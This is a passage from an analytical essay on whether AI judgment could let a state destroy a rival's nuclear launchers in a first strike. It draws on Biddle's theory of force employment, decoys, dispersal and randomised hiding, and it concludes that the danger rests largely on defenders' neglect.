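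Fearon reports a stronger claim by Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, who argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't willing to go that far, and this caution seems right, because a problem that is intractable in its worst cases can still be easy in the cases that come up. Fearon also makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the theory of computing. If a commander chooses between options by flipping a coin in private, an AI could in principle predict the result from the physics of the flip, but it has no way to get the detailed information it would need.

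The sceptics doubt that an AI would disarm a nuclear rival with today's sensors and weapons, and Pimpale thinks it could help to build ones that would make this possible. These claims are mostly about different things, so both can therefore be right. AI could be dangerous even if neither is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis.

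### Whether Biddle's theory carries over

Biddle showed how much the same force can gain from being used well, though he did not write about nuclear war. His theory might support the idea that judgment can replace assets in a nuclear strike, but only if the gain comes from something a nuclear attacker can also do.

Most of Biddle's modern system exists to keep soldiers alive while they cross ground under fire. Warheads on their way to silos hardly need such protection, because they cross thousands of miles in half an hour or less and missile defences are too thin to stop many of them. The attacker's problem is finding targets, and Biddle's tactics for attackers are of little help with that.

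Suppressive fire is a partial exception. In Iran in 2026, the threat of attack seems to have kept many surviving launchers from firing, and an attack on a command network might do something similar for an hour or two. But infantry suppress a machine gun so that someone can get close enough to destroy it, and a nuclear attacker can't send anyone to destroy a launcher it hasn't found.

The comparison with ground combat fits the defender much better. Crews on patrol disperse and hide for the same reasons infantry do, and submarines at sea act as a reserve that an enemy's first strike can't reach. In the simulations of 73 Easting, two simple corrections on the Iraqi side raised the number of surviving Iraqi vehicles from about 5 to about 60, though the Americans fought as before. The Iraqis would still have lost the position, but a nuclear force that survived in that proportion would have kept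 its second-strike capability.

A defender also doesn't need all its crews to be good. Suppose 90 of 100 launcher crews are so careless that the attacker always destroys their launchers, and the other 10 hide well enough to have an even chance of surviving. The attacker destroys 95 launchers on average, the same as if every launcher had a 5 per cent chance of surviving, but the chance that none survives is 0.1 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. In an infantry battle, ten good squads among ninety bad ones would probably have to retreat with the rest.

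AI could increase this advantage. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, suggests that AI may help hiders as much as searchers. Underwater drones could imitate the sounds of a missile submarine and adjust them as conditions change, and software could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite data. Both armies in Ukraine already use many decoys that copy the heat and radar signatures of real equipment. If a defender had 100 launchers and 900 perfect decoys, an attacker with 500 warheads would destroy about 50 launchers, however good its judgment was. Decoys are also equipment, so the defender, like the attacker, would gain from building more as well as from better judgment.

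The best reply for the attacker is that real crews hide imperfectly, because they are tired, drive heavy trucks and have habits. Loss notes that mobile missiles can go only to certain places, are demanding to operate, and become conspicuous when they go on alert. Iraq's launchers stayed near major roads, and the U-boats had to cross the Bay of Biscay. An AI with twenty years of satellite pictures might learn which bridges can carry a launcher, which woods a particular regiment prefers, and how long its crews stay before moving. The Stratego program that beat the best human player shows how much a machine can infer from an opponent's moves.

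This reply is stronger because there is no fighting. The Germans could tell that something had gone wrong when their U-boats began to disappear, but they still took about six months to work out what it was. A launcher force in peacetime loses no launchers when an enemy learns its habits, so its crews may go on using the same woods for years, believing they are safe, and discover the mistake only when the warheads arrive.

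The attacker, however, needs the habits to be almost perfectly regular. If it could predict each launcher's position correctly 95 times out of 100, which would be a remarkable feat, five launchers would still be left, as in the second row of the table. The defender can also break habits more easily than the attacker can learn them. It knows where its launchers have been, so it can use AI to look for patterns in their movements before anyone else finds them. It can choose hiding places at random, as Fearon's general chooses with a coin. If it assigns 100 launchers by lot to 1,000 prepared sites, a searcher without useful sensors can only guess where they are. Armed forces often fail to take such precautions, as the Soviet navy did for years, but a state that worries about a disarming strike has an obvious reason to try.

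Biddle argued that new weapons make a skilled army much more dangerous to an unskilled one, but change less between two skilled armies. If the same holds for nuclear forces, better AI will be a much greater threat to an arsenal whose crews drive the same routes, crowd into a few garrisons and talk on the radio than to one whose crews hide well. That agrees with Lieber and Press's expectation that small, weak nuclear states will have the most trouble, and it suggests that much of the danger comes from what the defender neglects to do.
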